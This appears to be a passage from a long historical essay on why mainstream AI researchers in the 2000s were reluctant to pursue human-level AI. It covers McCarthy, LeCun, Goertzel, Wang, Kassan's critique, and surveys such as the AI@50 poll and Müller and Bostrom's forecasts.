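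He saw the largest gap between people and programs in heuristics, the rules of thumb for deciding what to try first when solving a problem. In the 1950s he had proposed an "Advice Taker", a program that people could improve just by telling it things. Almost forty years later, he wrote that neither he nor anyone else had begun to give a program heuristic advice this way. That is discouraging for Nilsson's plan, because a system that people can teach to do any job needs to accept this sort of advice.

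McCarthy also answered the charge that human-level AI was badly defined. He argued that some concepts are approximate by nature and that trying to define them precisely is a waste of time. Nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, but it is true that Hillary and Tenzing climbed it in 1953. Likewise, it can be true that Deep Blue lacked human-level intelligence even if nobody can draw the exact boundary. This is a good reply to the claim that the goal is meaningless, but it doesn't help a researcher decide whether a system close to the boundary has crossed it.

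McCarthy wanted colleagues to work on these obstacles directly, using whatever methods they preferred. He used mathematical logic, which he described in slides from 2004 as awkward, but less so than the other approaches people had tried. He thought the neural networks he knew of were too primitive for these problems to arise, but he expected more ambitious networks to run into them.

### The 2005 workshop on human-level AI

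Some neural-network researchers had the same goal. In his newsletter, Andrew Ng calls AGI one of the grandest challenges and recalls helping to organise a workshop on human-level AI at NeurIPS, the main neural-network conference, then known as NIPS. It took place in December 2005, when Ng was a young professor at Stanford. The organisers asked whether machine-learning methods that worked in limited settings could be combined to make progress toward human-level AI or, "less ambitiously", the level of a dog or a mouse. The invited speakers were all established researchers: Russell, Tom Dietterich, Yann LeCun, Jitendra Malik and Richard Sutton.

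LeCun, of New York University, suggested aiming for a rat's intelligence first. In his slides *Towards Human-Level AI*, which are probably from this workshop, he argued that researchers had been wrong to identify intelligence with chess and calculus, which had turned out to be fairly simple for a computer. No robot could yet run around by vision alone without bumping into things or falling into ditches. He thought the field was still quite far from a rat's intelligence, that most NIPS papers brought it no closer, and that some took it backward. He asked how researchers could stop trying to reach the Moon by building ever taller ladders.

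LeCun thought the popular methods were useful but "shallow", because they made a decision in one or two steps. He wanted colleagues to return to networks with many layers, in which each layer builds on the results of the one before. For example, depth can help a program determine whether an odd number of 20 switches are on. A program that can only compare the switches with a list of complete patterns needs 2¹⁹ entries, or 524,288, while one that starts with the first switch and updates its answer at each of the others needs only 19 steps. One of the networks in LeCun's slides had 90,857 adjustable numbers, and he wanted a framework for building machines with millions.

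LeCun also thought that fully probabilistic methods would not lead to the goal, because nobody could calculate the constant *Z*. The same problem made Markov logic require so much computation. He therefore considered the first item on Norvig's list of what an AGI would need a dead end. Like McCarthy, LeCun wanted the machine to do more of the work itself, but he hoped to give it as little prior knowledge as possible, whereas Lenat wanted to give it millions of facts.

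Others in this group were just as cautious about their progress. Bengio (2007) told a summer school in Toronto that no algorithm could yet discover high-level abstractions. The programme of CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) lists his lecture as "Deep Architectures for Baby AI".

The workshop shows that the disagreement about human-level AI had reached one of the field's largest conferences, but LeCun's remark about most NIPS papers implies that he was in a minority there. Nilsson said much the same of AI as a whole. Mainstream researchers disagreed about what the goal should be, but much less about what most of them did each day.

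### How they differed from the AGI community

Timing was the clearest difference. Goertzel and Voss hoped for AGI within ten years, whereas Nilsson expected it to take decades and McCarthy would not predict a date.

They also disagreed about whether to start building. People who designed a complete AGI in 2007 were betting that they already had most of the necessary ideas or would find the rest along the way. McCarthy and LeCun thought that some essential ideas were missing and that researchers should look for those first. Cassimatis and Lenat were closer to the AGI community, since both were building systems they meant to be general. Many in the AGI community also connected their work with the Singularity, while Nilsson's and McCarthy's arguments didn't depend on one.

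Some leading researchers had nearly the same goal as Wang and Goertzel. In July 2007 about 35 of them were due to meet near Boston for two days to draw up a research agenda for human-level AI, according to a record of the US government grant on Grantome, a database of research funding. The record describes a system that could potentially perform a wide range of tasks, including ones its designer had not foreseen, and that could reflect on and improve all its own abilities.

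The two groups later worked together. In October 2009 Goertzel and others met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to draw up a roadmap to AGI. They drew on two earlier workshops that Langley had organised with John Laird, one of the creators of Soar, and adopted most of a list of requirements that Laird had written with Robert Wray. The first requirement was that a system be able to take on new tasks without reprogramming. Adams and colleagues took their overall goal from Nilsson's 2005 article. They thought the greatest obstacle to progress, apart from the many technical problems, was that researchers had no common framework for working together and comparing results.

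## How critics explained the field's reluctance

People who wanted more work on AGI gave various reasons why so few of their colleagues pursued it. Some thought the field had lost track of its subject, and others blamed career concerns, company culture or the memory of past failures. Goertzel gave several such explanations after a visit to Google.

### Goertzel's visit to Google

Rumours that Google was secretly building an AGI had some basis. The company had hired many people with doctorates in AI and had plenty of money and computers. Its co-founder Larry Page had said publicly that search was only about 5 per cent finished, that the ultimate search engine would understand everything, and that AI might be just a few years away. Before giving a talk about AGI to Google's researchers and engineers on 30 May 2007, Goertzel mentioned the rumour to Norvig, who was going to introduce him.

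Norvig replied to the rumour with a joke, which Goertzel retold in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* In the joke, Page told Norvig he kept hearing about strong AI and asked if Google should be doing something about it. Norvig opened the project planning software, but it didn't go far enough into the future, so he wrote scripts to extend it and entered "Human-level intelligence" for the year 2030. Within an hour, someone had added another item, dated 90 days later, for the Macintosh version.

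Goertzel said he was paraphrasing from memory, so the wording may not be Norvig's, and a joke is weak evidence of what anyone expects. But Goertzel took the date, which was only a year later than Kurzweil's, as at least half serious.

Norvig also told Goertzel that he saw himself as building useful tools that would speed up the work of future AGI researchers, along with everyone else's. Goertzel granted that Norvig's date of 2030 for AGI might be right, or even too optimistic. But Norvig was 50, older than Goertzel, and would be 73 in 2030. Goertzel suspected that putting the goal 23 years away was a way of saying "Somebody else's problem!"

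Goertzel's other explanation was Google's culture. A friend who worked on AGI had interviewed for a job at one of the company's new offices and found the interviewers much more interested in programming skill than in research. The friend thought Google had more than enough money and engineers but too few thinkers, and would produce a clever toolbox that ran on huge amounts of raw data. Goertzel agreed. He considered AGI a deep conceptual problem, for which great code and lots of data were necessary but not enough. He added that companies become as large as Google by concentrating on practical products that make money quickly, not by trying to understand the essence of cognition. He thought Google could start an AGI project at any time with a trivial part of its resources, but would need a different culture to succeed. He predicted that if Google ever had an AGI, it would buy it rather than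 build it.

"Somebody else's problem" is a guess about Norvig's motive. The claim about code and data concerns what AGI requires, so it could be true whatever anyone's motives were. In the comments on the post, a reader supported it with a mistake by Google's translation system. In a sentence about a boat going through a lock, the system had translated "lock" as *cerradura*, the Spanish word for a lock on a door, not on a canal. The mistake shows that the system used context poorly, but not that the solution had to be conceptual, because a system might learn from word counts in enough text which kind of lock boats go through. In 2007 neither Goertzel nor his critics could point to an experiment that settled the question.

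### A field without a common subject

In a 2006 paper, Wang argued that AI was not what it should be, because mainstream researchers worked on problems in particular domains. In his June 2007 talk, he added that this had left AI as a group of loosely related topics without a common foundation, which caused an "identity crisis".

If people who study vision and people who study planning have no theory in common, neither group is responsible for the whole mind. A researcher who proposes a general system then has trouble finding reviewers who can judge more than one part of it. This would explain the field's reluctance without anyone having acted in bad faith.

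Mainstream researchers described the same history more favourably. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson write in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* (2014) that researchers moved to more "manageable" and "realistic" goals once they saw how hard the original ones were. The paper notes that Russell and Norvig's textbook calls this change "AI adopts the scientific method". According to the textbook, researchers now build on existing theories, rely on theorems and experiments rather than intuition, and work on real applications instead of toy examples.

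Researchers who give up a very hard problem for a manageable one will usually get better-tested results, but those results may never add up to a mind. Wang and colleagues doubted that they would, because of how computer scientists ordinarily work. They specify which output should go with each input, find a fixed procedure that produces it, and write the program. This suits sorting a list of names, which should come out the same way every time. But a person who meets a problem twice may handle it differently the second time, because she has learned something or is in a hurry. Wang and his co-authors wanted systems that put together small steps as they went, depending on their past experience and current situation. They conceded that each such sequence of steps could be called an algorithm, but only one that runs once.

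They also thought that once a computer plays chess well, ordinary people stop regarding the game as a sign of intelligence because they correctly notice that the program doesn't work the way human thinking does.

Marvin Minsky was much harsher about the field he had helped to found. In an interview in the 1990s, he complained that only a small community had concentrated on general intelligence and that "No one has tried to make a thinking machine". Goertzel and Pennachin began the preface to their AGI book with this complaint. In a 2003 speech at Boston University, Minsky said that AI had been brain-dead since the 1970s. He also complained that graduate students were wasting years soldering and repairing robots instead of making them smart, while almost nobody but Lenat was working seriously on common sense.

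Minsky's first complaint is too strong if taken literally. In his account of the field, Wang mentions several ambitious early projects to build a thinking machine, all of which failed. If researchers had repeatedly tried and failed, it is less surprising that their students chose something else.

### Wang and Goertzel's eight objections

Wang and Goertzel also answered sceptics directly. Their introduction to the proceedings of the 2006 workshop, *Aspects of Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), responded to eight objections, which Wang lists on his website:

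- Nobody could ever build an AGI.
- General intelligence does not exist.
- Special-purpose systems do their jobs better than general ones.
- Ordinary AI research already covers AGI.
- The time for working on AGI has not yet come.
- The whole subject is hype.
- Research on AGI produces no useful results.
- An AGI would be a danger to people.

All eight are claims that someone could check, at least in principle, and none is about careers or money. The AGI community had answers to most of them.

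Wang thinks some doubts about whether AGI is possible come from misunderstanding what it is meant to do or what computers can do. If "general" meant able to solve every problem, AGI would be impossible, since mathematicians have proved that there are problems no program can solve. The 2007 chapter avoided this objection by requiring only the potential to solve any problem, given the proper experience. That is still a demanding requirement, since some problems would remain unsolvable however much experience a system had. On his website, Wang also describes a weaker requirement, that a system can try to solve any problem it can represent, which is closer to what people do.

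Serpico and Frixione (2018) report in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in AGI Research* that the chapter, when discussing whether general intelligence exists, quickly dismissed any connection with the *g* factor that psychologists study. This was convenient because AGI researchers then didn't have to wait for psychologists to settle their disagreement over whether *g* is a real ability or just a statistical pattern in test scores. But Goertzel liked the word "general" partly because it recalled *g*, and Serpico and Frixione think the dispute should matter to people who draw on human psychology for ideas about AGI.

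Wang partly accepted the objection that current AI already included AGI. AGI projects used the same techniques as other AI research, such as neural networks, logic and search, but he argued that using them in a general-purpose system leads to very different design decisions. For example, a translation program can rely on a table of phrases alone, whereas a general system has to store what it learns from translation in a form that also helps it answer questions or plan a journey.

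Goertzel in effect replied to the charges of hype and fruitlessness in his preface to *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), which he edited with Wang. He compared the book's chapters, written in 2006, with the older ones in the first AGI book. The earlier book had descriptions of early-stage projects and theories that assumed nearly infinite computing power, while the new one had experimental results, including one in which his Novamente system learned to play fetch in a simulated world from repeated partial rewards. He concluded that the "AGI Winter" was thawing but admitted that it was still hard to say how close the goal was.

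The fetch experiment was a real but small result. Specialised programs could already learn such behaviours from rewards, so a sceptic needed to see the same system learn something quite different without being redesigned. The preface is better evidence against the claim that AGI research was only hype than against the claim that it was too early.

The community also took the objection about danger seriously enough to hold a workshop panel on developing AGI responsibly. Wang says that most AGI researchers expect their work to benefit people, and that the open questions about safety are a reason to speed up research. That argument is persuasive only if safety research advances as quickly as AGI itself.

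### Recollections of stigma

Legg has described first-hand what colleagues thought of people who worked on AGI. In 2023 he told TIME that when he interviewed people for jobs at DeepMind, he often brought up how soon AGI might arrive to see how they reacted, because a lot of people found the subject "completely bonkers". Around 2001, after reading a book by Kurzweil, he had estimated a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028. He recalls that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading neural network researchers, thought he was "pretty crazy" to predict this, though by 2023 neither did. The host of Google DeepMind's podcast quotes Legg as saying that people once considered AGI "the lunatic fringe".

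Goertzel (2007) saw signs that the stigma made people hide their interest. In a talk that came out in early 2007, he said that many academics at the 2006 workshop were more interested in general intelligence and superhuman AI than they liked to admit in academic settings. He estimated that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at a typical AI conference, or 2.5 per cent, wanted to talk about human-level AI. He considered this progress because there had been no sessions on it five years earlier. He expected a revival within 5 to 15 years, and thought that one exciting announcement would be enough to make the field grow rapidly.

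However, those academics had chosen to attend a workshop on AGI, so their views are poor evidence of what the other 1,950 people at a conference privately thought.

DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. According to a profile on the website of SPE, a society for petroleum engineers, he began to say that he would talk about approaches to building something, stopped, and then said "AGI". The profile's writer thought he paused because he had suddenly realised he was saying his ambition aloud, but the audience was about as friendly to AGI as any in the world, and he may have paused because he was nervous.

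The people who gave these accounts agree that talking about AGI could make a researcher look foolish, but they say much less about whether it cost anyone a job or a grant. Legg earned his doctorate with a thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*, won a prize for it and got a research position in London. His case shows an able person could work on AGI in a university, though others may have left the subject without anyone recording it. Early ridicule also makes a better story for people who later succeeded, which gives them a reason to remember it vividly.

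### Kassan's verdict

Critics outside the field accused AI researchers of promising too much, rather than of being too timid. Peter Kassan, a computer scientist, believed they had spent fifty years making promises they could not keep. In *A.I. Gone Awry: The Futile Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Skeptic* magazine in 2006, he divided the quest into brain-like networks, programs that manipulate symbols, and robots, and argued that each had failed.

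He objected to plans to copy the brain, pointing out that nobody had modelled even a roundworm's nervous system. The human cortex has about a thousand trillion connections between neurons. He estimated that if each took one line of code, the program would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows and, at the usual rate of mistakes, would contain about 20 trillion errors.

This calculation treats data as code. A program can apply the same few lines to every connection, just as a spreadsheet can add up a million rows with one formula, so the number of programming errors does not grow with the number of connections. Kassan's error rate came from code that people write by hand, though he thought the distinction between code and data unimportant. His argument still holds on one point, which is that somebody would have to measure all those connections, and that was far beyond anyone's ability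 in 2006.

He also underestimated the networks that researchers were already using. He wrote that a typical network had no more than 64 inputs and usually no more than a hundred or so connections, but one in LeCun's slides had about 90,000 adjustable numbers. He also argued that nobody could test a network with 64 inputs, because even a grid of 64 black or white squares can show 2⁶⁴ different patterns, or about 18 billion billion. But nobody tests a word processor on every possible document either. A sample of unseen cases, like the articles in the translation contests, is enough to estimate how often a system goes wrong, though not to prove that it never will.

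Kassan's case against symbol-based programs was better. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence." Here "they" refers to the group, but replacing "advocated" with "feared" makes it refer to the committee. A program can't determine which is right from grammar alone. It also needs knowledge about committees and parades, and no program of the time had nearly enough.

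Kassan collected the promises made for Lenat's Cyc project, which was supposed to supply the knowledge that people share. Lenat had expected that by 1994 Cyc would hold between 30 and 50 per cent of that knowledge and learn by reading, and that by 2001 it would have knowledge of human breadth and depth. In 2002 Cyc's website still quoted him as saying, "We stand on the threshold of success." His main co-worker, R. V. Guha, had left in 1994 and said that people generally viewed Cyc as a failed project.

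Kassan singled out one robot, Cog, from Rodney Brooks's laboratory. Its builders had hoped to give it the abilities of a six-month-old baby and later those of a two-year-old, but he wrote that it never reached the first stage. Wang's list of active AGI projects includes both Cog and Cyc, along with the brain-inspired approach of the inventor Jeff Hawkins, which Kassan discussed at the start of his article. Wang saw these projects as attempts to return to a neglected goal, while Kassan saw them as reasons to give it up.

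Kassan concluded that AI had produced "nothing but promises and failures" and had become a degenerating research programme. The philosopher Imre Lakatos used that term for research whose followers keep adjusting their theories to explain away failures instead of making new predictions that come true. The missed dates for Cyc fit this description fairly well, but machine translation and driverless cars don't. Kassan could exclude those two only because he judged the field by the goal of human-level intelligence, which most of its members no longer pursued.

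He also compared AI with aviation. Fifty years after the Wright brothers flew in 1903, passengers were crossing oceans and pilots had broken the sound barrier, whereas AI had nothing comparable fifty years after Dartmouth. But Dartmouth was the start of an attempt, not a first success like the Wrights' flight. George Cayley set out the basic design of the modern aeroplane in 1799, and fifty years later nobody had flown one with an engine. Kassan's evidence supports the view that human-level AI was far off in 2006, but not his conclusion that the goal is a "mirage".

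### Careers, funding and the fear of another winter

If career concerns explain much of the reluctance, the researchers with the least to lose should have been the most willing to speak up for human-level AI, and to some extent they were. McCarthy and Nilsson had both retired from Stanford, and Minsky was nearly 80. But all three had also entered the field when general intelligence was its stated aim, which may explain their views. LeCun and Russell spoke up in mid-career, although both had secure positions.

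Career fears don't explain Hinton's and Bengio's views as well. For years they had worked on neural networks with many layers, which most of their colleagues considered a dead end. They were evidently willing to hold unpopular opinions, so if they thought Legg's forecast was crazy, it was probably because they found it implausible.

Goertzel's suggestion about Norvig's age is a similar explanation, and it can be partly checked against other people's forecasts. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predicted dates for human-level AI. More than a third were between 15 and 25 years after the forecast, a range that includes Norvig's 23 years, but the dates did not cluster around the end of the forecaster's expected life. This doesn't rule out Goertzel's reading of Norvig, but it suggests that about two decades is simply a common answer. A distant date also need not be an excuse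 for inaction. Legg's date was about 27 years away when he chose it, and he took it seriously enough to return to university to study AI.

There is good evidence that funding pushed researchers toward short-term work. In April 2005 John Markoff of the *New York Times* reported that DARPA's spending on computer science at universities had fallen from $214 million in 2001 to $123 million in 2004, while its total spending on the subject had risen slightly. Scientists complained that the agency wanted results sooner. A professor who depended on such grants had a reason to propose a better translation system rather than research on artificial general intelligence.

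However, the same agency paid for some ambitious and fairly general work. From 2003 it funded CALO, a project in which some 300 researchers tried to build an office assistant that could learn, reason and cope with surprises. The US government also gave a grant for the 2007 workshop on human-level AI near Boston. So money was available for general systems, at least to established researchers with a practical goal. Funding can explain why few researchers worked on AGI full time, but not why so many researchers thought it was far off.

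Some researchers also feared another AI winter. Markoff wrote in October 2005 that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in case people took them for "wild-eyed dreamers". Researchers who had started their careers around 1980 had watched companies abandon expert systems a few years later. Andrew Ng, who helped organise the 2005 workshop on human-level AI, describes a similar effect from a later wave of excitement. In his newsletter, he compares AGI with cold fusion, where repeated disappointments meant that even responsible scientists risked their reputations by discussing the subject.

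This fear is hard to separate from reasonable judgment. The failures that made researchers afraid of looking foolish were also evidence that human-level AI was harder than its supporters thought. A cautious researcher in 2007 would have behaved in much the same way whether she was protecting her reputation, learning from history, or both.

If the old objections to AGI had been only excuses, they should have disappeared when the incentives changed. By 2025 several of the richest companies in the world had made AGI their stated aim, and a researcher could become wealthy by working on it. Some researchers did change their minds about timing, but the objection to AGI as a research target remained. *Stop Treating ‘AGI’ as the North-star Goal of AI Research* (2025) argues that the idea of AGI makes it harder for researchers to set good goals and to separate hype from reality. Its writers may have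 had motives of their own, but financial incentives no longer favored their position.

### Why a motive does not refute an argument

Proof of a motive would not weaken most of the sceptics' arguments. Even if Norvig did choose 2030 because he would have retired by then, it would still be true that an exponential curve has no special date and that nobody had a system with all six of the components he listed. Anyone can check both points without knowing who made them.

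Motives do matter when a claim rests on someone's word. Hanson's veterans, for example, said that progress toward human-level AI was slow, and an outsider had to trust their experience. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking it equally likely that AGI is far off or near. If it is far off, a veteran will say so 90 per cent of the time. If it is near, an unbiased veteran will mistakenly call it far off 30 per cent of the time. On hearing "far off", the outsider should raise the probability that it is far off to

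0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 per cent.

Now suppose the veteran has a career reason to say "far off" and would say it 80 per cent of the time even if AGI were near. Then the probability rises only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent.

The motive makes the veteran's opinion almost worthless as evidence, but does not make that opinion evidence that AGI is near. Someone who discovers that every sceptic is biased should return roughly to the view she held before hearing from them.

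The same rule applies to Goertzel, who had a great deal at stake. He ran Novamente, a small company trying to build an AGI. According to the publisher's page for the AGI book, which describes the company's system, he and Pennachin were the system's chief architects. A small company with a good theory could beat Google if AGI depended mainly on understanding cognition, but Novamente had little chance if it depended on code, data and computers. Goertzel predicted that Google would buy an AGI, which is also what the founder of such a company might hope for, and a reader of his post told him to cheer up because Google might buy him out. Google did buy Legg's company, DeepMind, in 2014, although DeepMind had not built an AGI.

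Goertzel wrote that he wished, for society's sake, that Google would put its money and hardware into AGI, but that its current attitude was surely better for his business. He also said he had looked for evidence against his opinion of Google during the visit and found hardly any.

Goertzel's record is a better reason for caution than his motive. In April 2001, *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001) described the work of his previous company, Webmind, as "a True Digital Mind in the Making". He wrote that the team had turned a promising but incomplete design into a detailed one and had written much of the code. The company ran out of money that year, and no digital mind appeared. This doesn't prove that Novamente would fail, but it is a reason to discount his confidence that he understood the essence of the problem.

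The critics who agreed with Goertzel were not independent of him. *Digital Intuition*, a long description of the Webmind system by Goertzel, Wang and colleagues, credits Wang with major contributions and Pennachin with substantial ones, and Legg had also worked for Goertzel. When these four described a field that had abandoned its original goal, they were drawing partly on the same experience at one company.

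## Whether insiders dismissed the long-run prospect

Most accounts of the stigma around AGI describe how researchers reacted when someone else raised the subject, but seldom record what those researchers expected to happen. The best evidence of their expectations comes from AI@50, the conference held at Dartmouth on 13–15 July 2006 to mark the field's fiftieth anniversary. Participants debated whether AI should imitate people, made forecasts for 2056, and voted on when machines would match human intelligence.

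### The founders' forecasts for 2056

Five people from the 1956 Dartmouth project returned for the anniversary, and their views of the next fifty years differed widely. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not certain by 2056. Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of pattern recognition, expected computers to plan more and to have something like feelings by then, but not to reach human level. Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination, and hoped people would always control them. Ray Solomonoff, who had gone to the 1956 meeting to persuade the others that machine learning mattered, believed really smart machines were not far off. He saw the danger as political, because computing gives individuals and governments power they can misuse.

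Minsky gave no date. He thought progress depended on a few bright researchers following their own ideas instead of their advisers', and he regretted that so many students went into business or law. Kurzweil, who was not one of the five, gave his 25-year forecast for the Turing test, and many in the audience disagreed.

Only More came close to saying that human-level AI is impossible, and he was talking about imagination in particular. But the founders may not have been typical of researchers in 2006.

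### The AI@50 poll

The organisers also gave the audience wireless voting devices and asked them 39 multiple-choice questions over the three days. One question that became well known was about the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. 41 per cent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent answered "never".

Fifty-nine per cent of the voters thought machines would eventually achieve the field's original goal, including those who answered "more than 50 years". The 82 per cent who answered either "more than 50 years" or "never" had therefore not all written off that goal.

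For a long time it was hard to tell how much weight these percentages could bear. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, a page by a project that collects AI forecasts, describes the poll as seemingly informal and the number of voters as unknown. The philosopher Vincent Müller, who had attended the conference, and his Oxford colleague Nick Bostrom obtained the results from the organisers. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, published the counts for that question and for two related ones from the same day:

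| Answer | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | People understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 23 (19%) | 44 (49%) | 51 (46%) |
| Later | 50 (41%) | 26 (29%) | 44 (40%) |
| Never | 50 (41%) | 19 (21%) | 15 (14%) |
| Total | 123 | 89 | 110 |

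The first column shows that 123 people voted on the famous question. The median answer was "more than 50 years", with or without the "never" votes. The question asked for the earliest date, so some voters may have expected the actual date to be later still.

The other two columns suggest that many people who said "never" did not mean that human-level AI is impossible. Fifty people said machines would never simulate every aspect of intelligence, but only 15 said nobody would ever understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. If the 110 people who answered the architecture question were all among the 123 who answered the famous one, then at most 13 of the 50 skipped the architecture question and at most 15 answered "never" to it. That leaves at least 22 who gave a date.

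Those 22 people expected scientists to learn enough to simulate human thought, but they also expected that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The two views are compatible, though the voters may have been careless. "Every aspect" could include a sense of humour, knowing what grief feels like, or consciousness. AI Impacts reports that Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, cautioned that some voters may have taken the question to be partly about whether machines could be conscious. A voter could also think that people will know how to build such a machine but never bother to. The phrase comes from the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, which made it a natural choice for an anniversary, but it set a demanding test that a machine could fail even if it did every job on Nilsson's list.

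Muehlhauser also suspected that many of the voters were college students. Müller and Bostrom describe the audience as many prominent researchers, a few theoreticians and a set of graduate students whom DARPA had paid to attend. Several dozen students were there. If 40 of them voted, the share of the other 83 voters who said "never" could be anywhere from 12 per cent (10 voters), if all the students said it, to 60 per cent (50 voters), if none did. The poll is therefore weak evidence of how many established researchers thought the goal impossible.

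The finding that most of the audience expected a long wait is more reliable. Even if 40 students voted and none of them chose a date within 50 years, at most 23 of the other 83 voters (28 per cent) did.

Researchers had probably become more cautious since the early 1970s. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at adult human level. Müller and Bostrom give his results as 1 per cent for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people rather than percentages. If so, 60 per cent of those who answered expected human-level AI within fifty years. At AI@50 the share was 19 per cent, or 32 per cent without the "never" answers. The 1972 question set a lower bar, which accounts for some of the difference, but the field had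 also gone through both AI winters between the two polls.

### Other surveys of the period

Surveys of other groups gave earlier dates, with one exception. In 2005 the sociologist William Bainbridge reported the views of 26 contributors to a series of reports on "converging technologies", meaning nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. According to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, their median date for having the knowledge and computing power to build machines equivalent to the human brain was 2085, and they rated the benefit of such machines to humanity 5.6 out of 10.

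AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes an online poll from 2007 in which the futurist Bruce Klein received 888 answers. In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at the second AGI conference, and in 2011 Bostrom and Anders Sandberg questioned 35 people at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom's own survey, in 2012 and 2013, covered four groups. The medians are easiest to compare side by side:

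| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked to date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 contributors to technology reports | Ability to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain | 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 people at the Dartmouth anniversary | Machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 "friends", online | AI that surpasses human-level intelligence | About 2050 |
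| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | AI that passes a Turing test | 2040 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 72 people from two AGI conferences | Machines that can do most human professions | 2040 |
| Same | 43 people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | Same | 2048 |
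| Same | 26 members of the Greek AI association | Same | 2050 |
| Same | 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors | Same | 2050 |

From 2009 on, the figure is the median year by which respondents thought the chance would reach 50 per cent. The earlier surveys asked for a single date, which respondents could interpret as they liked.

*A summary of AI surveys* (Grace, 2015) notes that nearly all the surveys that asked for probabilities put the 50 per cent date between 2040 and 2050. Grace thought this was mostly evidence that people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions. Her table gives 2040 for the most-cited authors, but they gave 2050, and 2040 is Müller and Bostrom's figure for all their respondents together.

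The table also suggests that the answer depended on which group was surveyed. Each survey had a selection effect, a distortion from whom the pollster asked or who chose to answer, and these effects don't all skew the results in the same direction.

Bainbridge's group gave the latest specific date in the table, even though its members had written about how new technologies would combine to transform society. Enthusiasm for technology in general evidently did not make people expect thinking machines soon. The 26 respondents came from government agencies, national laboratories, universities and companies, and few worked in AI, so the survey shows very little about AI researchers.

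Klein had connections with both the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, and he asked people he described only as friends. His sample was by far the largest, but that doesn't help much. In a random sample of 888 people, a result of 50 per cent would normally be within about 3 points of the true figure. That margin covers only chance in who was picked, and a larger sample shrinks it without reducing the error from asking one's friends.

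The AGI-09 sample was small but better documented. Eleven of the 21 were academics, including six doctoral students, and all but four said they were actively doing AI research. They gave a 10 per cent chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2020 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that AGI conference attendees are probably highly selected for optimism about timing. It also wasn't clear what they were forecasting. Some asked which Turing test was meant, and the surveyors told them to assume an hour's conversation instead of five minutes, because a chatbot might pass the shorter test by trickery.

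Respondents also disagreed about what would be hard. Some thought an AI would do Nobel-quality research before it passed the Turing test, because even a machine that was good at science would have to fake human boredom and irrationality to pass for a person. Most thought that extra funding, $100 billion in most versions of the question, would bring the dates forward by only a few years. This is one of their more believable answers because they stood to receive the money.

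A poll at a meeting of enthusiasts can mislead about what the wider field expects. Goertzel guessed that 50 of the 2,000 people at a typical AI conference wanted to talk about human-level AI. Suppose 90 per cent of those 50 expect it by 2050, and 20 per cent of the other 1,950 do. A poll at a separate conference for the 50 would find that 90 per cent expect human-level AI by 2050, while a poll of all 2,000 would find that 22 per cent do.

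*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) argued that AI@50, Klein's poll and its own survey all suggested that significant numbers of informed people thought AGI likely around the middle of the century. It concluded that "human-level AGI just around the corner" was no longer a fringe belief. Its own survey supports this for people at AGI conferences, but AI@50 does not support it for mainstream researchers, the group whose opinion was in question. The paper described the AI@50 voters as handpicked academics who mostly did not work on AGI, and only 9 of the 123 chose a date within 25 years.

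### What Müller and Bostrom's survey adds

Müller and Bostrom's survey is the most useful of these for comparing insiders with the AGI community, because both groups answered the same questions. Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence" that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is close to Nilsson's employment test. They avoided the terms "artificial general intelligence", "singularity" and "human-level" because they thought these would annoy some researchers or associate the survey with a particular camp.

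The most-cited authors gave a 10 per cent chance by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. The people from AGI conferences gave 2022, 2040 and 2065 for the same probabilities. These dates differ by at most ten years, much less than the dismissal of AGI researchers as a lunatic fringe would suggest. The two groups disagreed more about method. Nearly half of the AGI group (46 per cent) thought that copying a whole brain in software was among the approaches most likely to contribute, and none of the most-cited authors did.

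However, only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors replied, and about 15 of them thought the chance would reach 50 per cent by 2050. The share of all 100 who held that view could therefore be anywhere from about 15 per cent, if none of the other 71 agreed, to about 86 per cent, if they all did. Nobody can narrow that range without knowing why people didn't reply, and the most obvious reason, that sceptics didn't think the survey worth answering, would bias the results toward early dates. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to answer. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and thought that anyone discussing imminent superintelligence didn't understand AI's failures.

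Müller and Bostrom tried to measure whether non-response had biased their results. They picked 28 people who had not replied, 17 of them from the most-cited group, and pressed them by personal email. Three answered, and the dates they predicted were not especially late. Three answers are too few to settle the question, and those who answered may have differed from the 25 who still refused.

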